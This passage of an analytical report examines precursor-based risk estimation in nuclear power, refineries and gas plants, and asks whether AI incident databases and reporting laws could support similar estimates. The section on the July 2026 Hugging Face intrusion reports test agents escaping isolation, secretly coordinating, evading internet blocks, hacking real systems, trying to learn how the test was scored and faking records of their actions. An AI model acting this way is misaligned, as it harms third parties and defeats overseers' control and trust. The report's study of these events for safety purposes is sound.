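The first report gave Three Mile Island a grade of 1. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) point out that the relief valve that stuck open there could have closed, so the accident wasn't inevitable and its grade should have been lower. With that grade, the 52 grades total about 1.94. Dividing by 432 reactor-years gives 4.5 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, the top of the report's range. Counting only Three Mile Island gives a rate of 2.3, and counting only the other 51 grades gives 2.2.

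Adding grades can also count the same risk twice, even when no accident has occurred. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in ten years and its emergency generator is out of order 1 percent of the time. If core damage follows whenever the two coincide, the true rate is 0.1 × 0.01 per year, or one in 1,000 years. An analyst will get this rate by grading every loss of power at 1 percent, or by grading every generator fault by the chance of losing power before the repair. But a programme that collects both kinds of precursor and adds all the grades will get one in 500 years.

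Johnson and Rasmuson's Bayesian method avoids this problem. In the 1993 calculation described earlier, the analyst uses losses of power to update the rate of the initiating event and generator failures to update the probability on the generator's branch, then multiplies through the event tree once. Each observation affects one number, and each accident path appears once in the result. The 1993 calculation can't show whether the method is accurate, because it covered a single year in which no reactor core was damaged.

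Other statisticians proposed corrected ways to combine the grades. In *The Performance of Precursor-Based Estimators for Rare Event Frequencies*, Bier and Yi (1995) examined how such estimators perform. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* applied four estimators to the precursors from 1990 to 1993: the plain sum and alternatives by Cooke and Goossens, by Bier, and by Abramson.

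All estimators of this kind reduce random variation but add error from the analysts' grading. If 100 precursors each have a true 1 percent chance of becoming an accident, a plain count of accidents is very noisy: it will be zero 37 percent of the time and two or more 26 percent of the time. The sum of the grades will always be one if the analysts grade each event correctly. But if they mistakenly grade each event at 0.1 percent, the sum will be 0.1, and collecting more precursors won't correct the error. The institute and the first report's analysts couldn't both have been right about Browns Ferry, and better arithmetic would not have shown which was closer.

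### What later reactor experience shows

The second report covered 1980 and 1981 and estimated 1.6 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, about a fourteenth of the earlier figure. Sattison attributes the drop to more reliable systems, added protection and less coupling between failures. Chance probably contributed too. Three events supplied about 85 percent of the first report's total, so a short period without such an event would have looked much safer even if the risk had not changed.

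By 2016, American reactors of the usual water-cooled type had accumulated about 3,840 reactor-years of operation, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* by Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Three Mile Island was still their only core damage accident. Roughly 3,400 of those reactor-years came after the period covered by the first report, enough to test some of the estimates.

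| Assumed rate of core damage | Source | Accidents expected in 3,400 reactor-years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 430 | First report | 7.8 | 0.04% |
| 1 in 6,250 | Second report | 0.54 | 58% |
| 1 in 20,000 | Average of recent plant models | 0.17 | 84% |
| 1 in 2,000 | Ten times the plant models' average | 1.7 | 18% |

The first figure was badly wrong as a forecast. Basin and colleagues had expected this and said that the estimate wasn't predictive, because owners had already changed equipment and procedures in response to the events it was based on. The record is consistent with all the other figures, but a clean record would not have been very surprising even if the plant models were too optimistic by a factor of ten.

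The plant models in the table come from owners' submissions for 61 reactors, mostly from 2008 or later. Their estimates range from about one accident in 250,000 reactor-years to one in 10,000. Siu and colleagues also estimated the rate from the American record alone, which has one accident in 3,840 reactor-years. Their 90 percent interval runs from about one in 100,000 to one in 1,250, which easily includes the models' average.

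Worldwide experience suggests a higher accident rate. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, several researchers divided the number of past accidents by the world's total reactor-years of operation. Siu and colleagues collected estimates ranging from one accident per 10,000 reactor-years to one per 500. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as an accident. One counted 11, including accidents at early experimental reactors, while another counted three, treating the melted reactors at Fukushima as a single event. Wheatley and colleagues counted five in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 3,000.

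If every reactor in the world had matched the recent American average of one in 20,000, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.75, and the probability of accidents at three separate sites would have been about 4 percent. Siu and colleagues reply that the world's reactors aren't exchangeable, because they differ in design, rules and exposure to earthquakes and floods, and many have improved since their early years. This is a fair objection to using a world average for one American plant, but it also means that the world's accidents can't confirm the American models.

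Wheatley and colleagues added up precursor grades for the American fleet over time. Their estimate fell a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to a level that they say supports plant-model figures below one in 10,000. The grades come from the same kind of plant model and share its errors, which weakens that support. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the regulator's models failed to capture 30 percent of the more serious American precursors between 2000 and 2010.

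### What the programme does now

The programme has moved away from trying to measure the accident rate. In 1983 its director told Nuclear Regulatory Commission advisers that it was meant to estimate an overall frequency of severe core damage. The reports on 1984 to 1986 no longer gave an average frequency, only the number of precursors in each band of grades. By 2004 the Commission was describing the programme as a partial check on the main accident scenarios in plant models.

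The programme's role is mostly practical, according to the 2024 description. A national laboratory screens 100 to 200 event reports a year and drops about 85 percent of them. Analysts grade the rest, use what they learn to improve the regulator's plant models, and share the results with reactor owners. Significant precursors are also included in reports to Congress. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, updated in July 2025, the public can search an online database of every precursor since the programme began.

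The programme still looks for trends in how often precursors occur. It tests all precursors together and eight overlapping groups, such as precursors involving emergency generators, and reports a trend when the p-value is 0.05 or less. If the precursor rates had not changed and the nine tests were independent, there would be a 37 percent chance of at least one test showing a trend. Sattison warned against inferring overall risk trends from the reports up to 1997, because the selection rules and models kept changing.

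Ranking needs less accuracy than forecasting. If every grade were ten times too low, the regulator would still investigate the right events first, but might miss some that fell below a threshold.

### Did precursors predict the Texas City explosion?

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit that raised the octane rating of gasoline. A faulty level reading led them to overfill a distillation tower. The tower's relief valves opened and sent liquid into a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching such releases. The drum vented to the open air instead of to a flare, and flammable liquid shot out and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

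Kalantarnia, Khan and Hawboldt used the accident to test dynamic risk analysis. Their event tree begins with too much liquid entering the tower and has 17 barriers and 190 end states, each classed as an upset, a shutdown or a release. The researchers updated the barriers' failure probabilities year by year, using a list of shutdowns and the accident investigators' list of eight releases or fires at the unit between 1994 and 2004.

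The thesis reports each year's risk in dollars and values a release at $10 million. Dividing the risk by this value gives a release probability of 0.00026 before the update and 0.0097 after 11 years. A straight line fitted to the yearly figures gives 0.0091 for year 12 (2005). Kalantarnia concludes that the accident was predictable and might have been prevented with this method.

The model predicted a release or fire about once in 110 years, which was far too low for a unit that had averaged one every 16 months. If each year's estimate is treated as a forecast for the next, the forecasts add up to 0.05 releases between 1994 and 2004, but there were eight. A simple count gives a much better forecast. Eight events in 11 years is 0.73 a year, which implies a 52 percent chance of at least one in 2005.

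The model's figure may be a probability per overfilling, although the thesis treats it as a yearly probability. If it is per overfilling, the unit would have needed about 75 overfillings a year to produce its actual number of releases. The forecast doesn't give the number of overfillings, so it can't be used to check this.

Kalantarnia then combines the yearly probabilities into a total of just over 3 percent and calls a release at that level imminent. The total includes only the years with a release, plus 2005, and counts 1994 three times because it had three releases. A second calculation wrongly uses the slope of the fitted line, 0.0008, as the yearly rate of releases, when the slope measures how fast the probability was rising.

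The estimate grew 37-fold, rising in each of the 11 years, including five with no release or fire. This steady rise is the more persuasive part of the study, but a well-run unit with the same kind of log would also have appeared to deteriorate, because Kalantarnia had no count of ordinary upsets and so most of the barriers' successes were missing. The releases themselves became less frequent, with five in the first five years and three in the next six.

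Hindsight also shaped the choice of scenario, because the tree follows the path that investigators reconstructed after the explosion. Only one of the eight earlier events began at the tower that overflowed in 2005, and the cause of that event was a vent valve left open for more than 20 hours. A different tower had filled with liquid in February 1994, so an analyst in 2004 might well have drawn a tree for that tower instead. A proper test would have run the method on all 29 refining units and four chemical units at the refinery, using data up to 2004, to see whether the unit that exploded stood out.

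The records contained a warning that an engineer could have seen without the updated probabilities. In five of the eight events, the blowdown drum or its stack leaked flammable vapour or caught fire. In a sixth, liquid drained through the drum into the sewer, which then released vapour. An engineer who read these records together could have recommended connecting the drum to a flare. This supports the claim that the accident was preventable, but not that anyone could have calculated when an explosion would happen or how bad it would be. The model put the loss from a release at $10 million, and the actual loss was $1.5 billion.

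### Tests on a gas-processing plant

Rathnayaka and colleagues developed the SHIPP method (System Hazard Identification, Prediction and Prevention) and tried it on records from a plant that makes liquefied natural gas. In SHIPP, barriers against release, spread, ignition and escalation fail one after another. Baksh (2013) extended the method in *Predictive Accident Modeling Through Bayesian Network*, adding barriers for human error and management and allowing failures in any order. The model sorts abnormal events into six classes, from "safe" to "catastrophe".

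The plant's records for 2008 and 2009 contain 324 abnormal events. The table compares their breakdown by class with the breakdown Baksh's network implied before it was updated with any data.

| Class | Probability before the data | Expected in 324 events | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90.7% | 294 | 94 |
| Near-miss | 8.7% | 28 | 162 |
| Mishap | 0.51% | 1.7 | 46 |
| Incident | 0.059% | 0.19 | 19 |
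| Accident | 0.0015% | 0.005 | 3 |
| Catastrophe | 0.0002% | 0.0006 | 0 |

The original probabilities were badly wrong in every class with enough events to judge. Accidents were more than 600 times as common as expected. That is a good reason to update the probabilities, but the thesis's calculation hardly changes them in response to the data.

For each month, Baksh multiplies the original probability of each class by that class's share of the month's events, then rescales the results so they add up to one. The observed share isn't a likelihood in the sense used so far. The calculation also starts again from the original probabilities each month, so it doesn't carry over evidence from earlier months.

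The updated estimate can fall even when an accident occurs. In one month, one of the 12 events was an accident, but the estimated probability of an accident fell from 0.0015 to 0.0004 percent. In months without an accident, it fell to exactly zero. A Dirichlet update avoids both problems. If the original probabilities had the weight of 100 events, the three accidents among the 324 events would raise the estimate to 3.0015/424, or 0.7 percent.

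Baksh validated the network by comparing it with SHIPP. After ten months of data, the network gave an 87 percent probability that an event would be safe and SHIPP gave 85 percent, which the thesis accepts as a close match. But only two of the nine events in the tenth month (22 percent) were safe, far below both estimates.

The data also need checking, because one of two tables seems to have the wrong dates. The table used for this validation lists 219 events in the first ten months of 2008, while the two-year table lists 105 for the same months. Seven of the ten monthly records in the validation table reappear in the two-year table as months of 2009.

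Neither model was tested on major accidents. No catastrophe occurred in the two years, and the network's original estimate implied only a 1 in 1,700 chance of a catastrophe across 324 events. The monthly update then set the probability of a catastrophe to zero because none had been observed.

### What a fair test would need

The analysts in these studies called a method validated when it agreed with another model, with a rising trend or, in Kalantarnia's reactor case, with the same data used to make the forecast. A better test would begin with forecasts that nobody could adjust afterwards. Before the forecast period started, the analysts would give an outside body the event tree, the priors, the outcome definitions, the exposure and the rule for deciding which events count. They would also have to forecast for every unit in a group, not just one that later exploded.

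The test also needs a simple baseline, such as the site's own past rate or the industry average, because a complicated method is worth using only if it does better. At Texas City, the site's past rate would have been enough to reveal the problem.

A scoring rule then turns the comparison into a number. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe, so they can't expect to gain by exaggerating their caution or confidence. They score very badly when something they called nearly impossible occurs.

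One example is the gas plant's tenth month in the validation table, where the baseline is each class's share of the 210 events in the first nine months.

| Class | Network's estimate after month nine | Baseline | Events in month ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 75.5% | 24.3% | 2 |
| Near-miss | 24.1% | 52.9% | 3 |
| Mishap | 0.42% | 14.3% | 2 |
| Incident | 0.016% | 7.6% | 2 |

The natural logarithms of the probabilities for all nine events sum to −33.2 for the network and −13.8 for the baseline. The difference of 19.4 means that the baseline's probability for that month's events was about 270 million times the network's. Most of the difference comes from the two incidents, for which the network's probabilities were close to zero.

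Testing forecasts of major accidents takes many more plants. Suppose 1,000 plants together have one major accident a year. One forecaster gives every plant the same risk, one in 1,000. Another uses precursors to pick out 100 plants with a yearly risk of 0.55 percent each and gives the other 900 a risk of 0.05 percent. Both expect one accident a year in total, so only the location of the accidents can separate them. If the second forecaster is right, each accident improves that forecaster's score relative to the other's by an average of

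0.55 × ln 5.5 + 0.45 × ln 0.5 = 0.63

After five accidents, the evidence would typically favour the second forecaster by about 23 to one. An industry of that size could therefore finish the test in about five years if its plants kept comparable records.

The American nuclear industry can't check its estimates of accident probability against actual accidents, because its plant models imply only about one core damage accident in 200 years across the whole fleet. It can test forecasts of the more common events used to calculate those estimates, as Gribok and colleagues did with component failures. A good result would support the estimated failure rates of pumps and valves, but it would not test the estimated probability that several barriers fail together in a real emergency.

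## Do AI incident and near-miss reports hold the data that updating needs?

Several public databases now collect AI incidents, and a few laws require companies to report the most serious ones. For most kinds of AI, these records can't yet support the updates that engineers make for valves and pumps. They show that a kind of failure happens, but seldom how often per use or what stopped it from getting worse. California's data on driverless cars come closest to a process plant's, because the state collects figures on both collisions and miles driven.

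An update needs five things:

- a definition that settles which events to count
- a count that includes each event once
- the exposure, such as hours, miles or demands
- a record of which safeguards worked and which failed
- a reporting rate that is known, or at least stable

### Databases built from news reports

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review each submission. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports there in October 2025. By May 2026 it had 6,173 reports, according to its founder's talk to a government workshop (McGregor 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Most reports are news stories, and one incident can have many. The 75 driverless-car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied averaged 7.5 reports each, while 296 deepfake incidents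 averaged 3.8. An analyst who counted reports would therefore be measuring press interest as much as failures.

McGregor chose the word "incident" partly because "accident" leaves out intended harm, so the database covers misuse as well as malfunctions. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to classify the database's entries, tags about half of them as intentional. The beta update assumes a constant failure probability, which fits poorly when fraudsters change their methods once a safeguard starts to work. MIT also finds that only 2 percent of the incidents happened before a system's release, so the database contains little about failures in testing.

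The OECD's monitor finds news stories automatically and lists "hazards" as well as incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes these hazards as potential dangers. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish a hazard, which is a condition of a system, from a near-miss, which is an event. An analyst can count near-misses over a period of use, but can't count a warning that chatbots might give dangerous advice in the same way, because it isn't an event. The OECD's hazards include both circumstances and events, so someone would have to sort them before using them as precursors.

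Both databases depend on what journalists cover. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such sources over-represent dramatic events in English-language news and under-represent slow or diffuse harm. Journalists also rarely hear about failures that a safeguard stopped, so most of the safeguards' successes are missing from the databases.

Severity also matters because it separates precursors from accidents, but people who read the same reports disagree about it. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then agreed on final labels through discussion. The team compared eight language models with those labels. It measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement.

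The reviewers' independent ratings of harm severity had a kappa of only 0.31, and several models agreed with the final labels at least that well. The reviewers' kappa was 0.56 on the EU AI Act's risk levels, while four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the team clarified its instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached the reviewers' level of agreement on all five classifications.

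The pilot suggests that a model can sort reports about as consistently as two people. It is weaker evidence that the labels are right, because the team wrote the clarifications after studying errors on the same ten incidents. The team plans to check the models on other incidents.

### Incident counts against California's collision records

Abraham and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with California's much fuller record of collisions involving driverless cars being tested on its roads. Companies that test these cars must report collisions within ten days and their mileage once a year, or face penalties. The comparison runs from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, although the paper gives it as 85. The database had at most four incidents in any one month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions.

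The two monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12, so they hardly rose and fell together. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation only to 0.20, which chance could easily explain.

The team then used the same rules to place each month in one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", first from the database and then from the state's records. The phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7 percent. The unweighted kappa is therefore

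(0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062

which is barely better than chance. Part of the reason is that the database had no incidents at all in 54 percent of the months, while the state had at least one collision in every month. The two sources could never agree in those months.

The comparison reflects more than missing reports. The state's list includes collisions too minor to make the news, and the database's list seems to have included Tesla crashes. The team removed those crashes because a human was supervising the cars, but only for a later step. Still, an analyst who had only the database would face the same problems. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incident counts reflect the scale of deployment, reporting delays and media attention as well as the true rate of harm.

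The state's mileage figures help separate the effect of more driving from changes in how dangerous the cars are. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of database incidents per month was almost flat, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. The team takes this as a sign that more driving, rather than more dangerous cars, accounts for the incidents. The evidence is weak, because a trend at least that strong would appear by chance about 27 percent of the time if the rate had not changed.

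Finally, the team read the reports and used its knowledge of the industry to identify when the driverless-car companies Waymo and Cruise had expanded or withdrawn. This recovered two of the important changes in the state's data. Because the team already knew the industry's history, it is hard to tell how well experts would do with a newer technology.

### Miles for cars, estimates for chatbots

No state collects the equivalent of miles for general-purpose AI. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate it for one kind of harm, in which someone in the United States tells a chatbot about thoughts of suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them.

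| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Matches in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left in the OECD monitor after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

The OECD's count rose almost tenfold, but most of the matches are duplicates or general stories about chatbots and suicide. Only four individual cases remain across the two years. Meanwhile, the estimated share of conversations that went badly fell by almost half, because use grew faster than harm. Someone who updated a failure rate from the raw counts would have wrongly raised it.

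To make these estimates, the team started from ChatGPT's weekly users, extended the figure to other chatbots using web traffic, and applied OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It then used OpenAI's tests to estimate the share of harmful responses. Those tests used deliberately challenging conversations, so 60 percent is probably too high for ordinary ones. The direction of the trend is more reliable than the level, but only if the errors were similar in both years. With rough allowances for uncertainty, the team's model gave a 59 percent chance that harm per conversation was falling while use grew, and a 10 percent chance that it was rising. In the remaining cases, the trend was too close to flat to classify.

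For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had even less data. They measured exposure by the number of stars that programmers had given eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Stars show how popular a tool is with programmers, but not how many deepfakes people make with it.

Even with full access to a company's records, an analyst would have to choose a unit of exposure. One mile is fairly similar to another, but an AI agent may work for a minute or for days. OpenAI found that agents using exceptionally large amounts of reasoning were mainly responsible for the July 2026 incident described below. If agents ran for longer, the failure rate per run could rise even if their hourly behavior did not change.

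### What the law makes companies report

Official reports could supply what news stories lack, but the reporting laws cover few near-misses.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What companies must report | Near-misses covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Serious incidents | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force | Serious incidents | No |
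| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | Very few |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts in 2027 | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Few, if any |

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, which excludes near-misses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so the Act's reporting rule for those systems seems to have no practical effect yet. Reports on general-purpose models fall under a separate rule and go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that no EU body has a mandate to combine the reports made under the two rules or share them publicly.

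In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the duty covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also lists dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model, which wouldn't require an injury. Neither kind of incident counts if it happens in a safety evaluation. The reports go to the state's emergency office, and the law doesn't require companies to tell the public.

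The rules are still changing. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November, California announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Outside the EU and the United States, Wei and Heim list reporting mandates in China and South Korea. China's mandate requires companies to report illegal content, which has little to do with safeguards against accidents.

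Companies also disclose some incidents voluntarily. In July 2026, KQED could name only OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that had disclosed a model escaping its test environment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Mission Local reports that Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

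Counting these disclosures by date would show a sudden rise in escapes. Much of that rise may have come from companies deciding to disclose escapes, as probably happened with ship collisions after the Piper Alpha fire.

### The July 2026 intrusion as data

The best-documented AI precursor so far is the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They took credentials and some private data.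 Because this did some harm, though limited, the event is better described as a precursor than as a near-miss.

The initiating event could be the assignment of an impossible task, since METR found that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had such tasks. Even impossible tasks are hard to count. METR cites an estimate by the test's designers that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. It also reports that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among those 198.

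The table shows how an analyst might code the safeguards, using METR's investigation together with the accounts of OpenAI and Axios.

| Safeguard | What happened | Possible coding |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping agents separate | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages | Failed |
| Blocking internet access | Agents got around the block in May, and again in July after repairs | Failed at least twice |
| Staff response to an alert on 27 June | Staff decided to let the test continue | Failed |
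| Repairs after an outage in early July | The repairs cleared the message board, but agents had rebuilt it by 8 July | Worked briefly |
| Filters against cyberattacks | OpenAI had turned them off for the test | Not tested |
| Hugging Face's monitoring | The company detected the intrusion and cut off access on 13 July | Worked late |
| OpenAI's alert on 19 July | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests | Worked late |

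METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but did not investigate this. Coding the filters as failed would make them look less reliable than the evidence justifies, and coding them as successful would be a guess.

It is also unclear how much Hugging Face did to limit the damage. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says it detected the intrusion largely with its own AI. But many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped running early on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face cut off access. The attack had already slowed by then. METR doesn't know why so many runs ended together, so luck may have helped.

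The logs contain some successes. Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions by the agents, and Fortune (2026) reports that most failed. To use these failures as evidence about a safeguard, an analyst would need to know which attempts the safeguard blocked and which failed because the agent made a mistake.

Unlike a stuck valve, the agents could also interfere with the evidence. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained faked records of the agents' actions. The fakes it found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out more convincing ones. It also had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and those agents made errors.

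The choice of what to count would greatly affect the result. Suppose a company has run 50 large tests and one has led to an intrusion. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance of an intrusion per test is 3.8 percent, with a 90 percent interval from about 0.7 to 9 percent. If the analyst instead counts agents, and 700 of 20,000 were attackers, the estimated chance that an agent attacks is 3.5 percent, with an interval from 3.3 to 3.7 percent. This second interval is too narrow because the agents recruited one another, so their decisions weren't independent.

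METR's investigation doesn't supply the missing exposure data. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the two organisations agreed that it would not cover the effectiveness of safeguards. METR also didn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. In its own account, OpenAI describes unauthorised communication during training as rare but increasing over one training run. An analyst would need the number of runs and similar events to turn that into a rate.

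California's emergency office told a legislative hearing in August that the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The state's official count could therefore have stayed at zero, even though the intrusion was one of the year's most informative AI safety events.

### Proposals for near-miss reporting

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They classified the systems by features such as who reports, whether reporting is mandatory and whether it includes near-misses. Eight of the nine have reporting systems beyond independent databases, the kind that now dominates in AI.

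Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn from its failures and hold companies responsible for them. A company that expects a fine has a reason not to volunteer a near-miss. Regulators usually run the mandatory systems, while agencies without the power to punish often run the voluntary ones. Wei and Heim's model for a voluntary system is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it for the aviation regulator and can promise reporters anonymity and some protection from liability.

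Aviation also shows that an industry can measure its reporting rate. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the regulator's systems captured 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Reports came through one main system and at least ten others. If AI reporting systems overlapped in a similar way, an analyst could estimate the share of incidents missing from all of them by capture–recapture, which uses the number of incidents that appear in more than one system.

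Liability is a larger obstacle for AI companies. The database's founder argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) that a careful record of harm could become evidence in a lawsuit, so the companies that know most about failures have good reason not to write them down. McGregor suggests that companies use their lawyers to turn incidents into engineering requirements, and that governments start with security incidents, which companies are more used to sharing. A bill introduced in Congress in June, H.R. 9333, would define the main terms and create a path to federal reporting.

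Starting with security incidents is politically easier, but it could leave out important precursors. McGregor's talk describes a security incident as one in which an AI system is the target. In the Hugging Face intrusion, AI agents were the attackers, and nobody had told them to attack. A definition would need to include such cases explicitly.

METR has proposed independent investigations after serious misbehaviour by AI agents. According to The Decoder, investigators would be able to run the models involved, interview staff, read complete transcripts and search training data for similar events. The search would help most with updating, because it could supply both a count of similar events and the number of runs the count came from. METR's investigation at OpenAI took three researchers six days and about $400,000 worth of computing credits, so such investigations would be practical only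 for a small share of events.

Companies could report the remaining data as simple totals. California's large developers already send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The state could ask them to add the number of agent runs, the total hours of those runs, and how many escape attempts each safeguard stopped and how many it missed.

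## Could those reports yield a revised estimate of AI catastrophe?

An analyst could apply the formulas used for stuck valves in process plants to AI near-misses and calculate a probability of AI catastrophe. No published work appears to have done this. Researchers have forecast incident counts, modelled particular kinds of misuse and scored individual AI systems, and some have proposed learning from incidents once better records exist. The result of such a calculation now would depend mostly on the prior.

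### What existing models estimate

The simplest forecasts extend the incident counts. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) projects the number of incidents and hazards in the OECD's monitor. That number passed 500 a month by late 2023 and peaked at 844 in early 2024. The projected count exceeds 2,500 a month by 2030 in the worst case and falls below current levels in the best case, which assumes strong oversight. Both projections forecast news coverage as much as harm, and neither includes the probability that an incident grows into a catastrophe.

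Models of AI misuse estimate harm directly but make little use of incident data. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attempted attacks per year by the probability that every step of an attack succeeds and by the damage a successful attack does. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity, first for attackers with little or no AI and then for attackers whose AI reaches a given score on a standard test. A simulation combines these estimates into a distribution of yearly damage. A higher test score changes the result, but a new incident changes it only if the experts revise their estimates. Murray and colleagues say there is little data on harm from AI to check such models against.

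*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks and reports how much AI increases expected harm. Expected harm is an average, so it doesn't by itself show how likely a catastrophe is. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could mean a loss of that size every year, or a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $1 trillion.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) stays closer to the event trees of nuclear engineering. Assessors trace paths from an AI system's abilities to harm, then assign each path a likelihood band and a severity band, which Murray and colleagues describe as spanning orders of magnitude. Assessors choose the bands by judgement rather than from a record of failures.

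The nearest thing to a precursor method is *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), which proposes updating the probability that a failure leads to harm (the escalation probability under another name) as an organisation's incident data accumulate. But its formula estimates whether harm will follow in a single case. Learning from many cases requires a distribution over the escalation probability itself, such as a beta distribution. The paper's case study, the 2012 software failure at the trading firm Knight Capital, can't show how often failures cause losses, because it is a single failure chosen partly for its well-documented losses.

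Other work assesses individual AI systems. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose software that would compare a deployed system's behaviour with predictions and keep revising Bayesian ratings of the risk from its data, hardware and model. The software wouldn't observe the probability of harm, so someone would have to calibrate the ratings against real losses. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) multiplies several factors into a loss-of-control score. In contained tests, the score had a correlation of 0.57 with failure rates. It may help rank systems, but it isn't a probability, and the correlation would be the same if every score were halved.

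Insurers also want to know how often losses occur, but no systematic history of claims involving AI agents exists yet. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) therefore uses records of past losses only to check how large losses can be.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues held a workshop on these methods with 22 experts, described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Participants considered validation and updating to be among the least developed parts of the field. The catastrophes in the models haven't happened, and the near-misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented. Jackson and colleagues also note that most current models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Assuming independence leads the models to underestimate the probability of the full sequence, as it does with linked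 safety barriers.

### Two analysts and three near-misses

The two-part formula, which multiplies the near-miss rate by the escalation probability, can illustrate an update for AI. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the world has three serious AI near-misses in two years and no catastrophe. "Serious" might mean on the scale of the Hugging Face intrusion. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) notes that a United Nations scientific panel treated the largest event developers disclosed between May and September 2026 as an early warning of loss of human control.

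Two analysts start with the same Gamma(1, 1) prior for the yearly rate of near-misses, with a mean of one a year, but disagree about how many near-misses would become catastrophes. One thinks it is one in ten and uses Beta(1, 9), while the other thinks it is one in 1,000 and uses Beta(1, 999). After three near-misses in two years, both put the near-miss rate at (1 + 3)/(1 + 2), or 1.33 a year.

| | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(1, 999) |
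|---|---|---|
| Escalation probability before | 10% | 0.1% |
| Escalation probability after | 1/13 = 7.7% | 1/1,003 = 0.0997% |
| Catastrophes per year before | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Catastrophes per year after | 0.103 | 0.0013 |
| After two years with no near-misses instead | 0.033 | 0.00033 |

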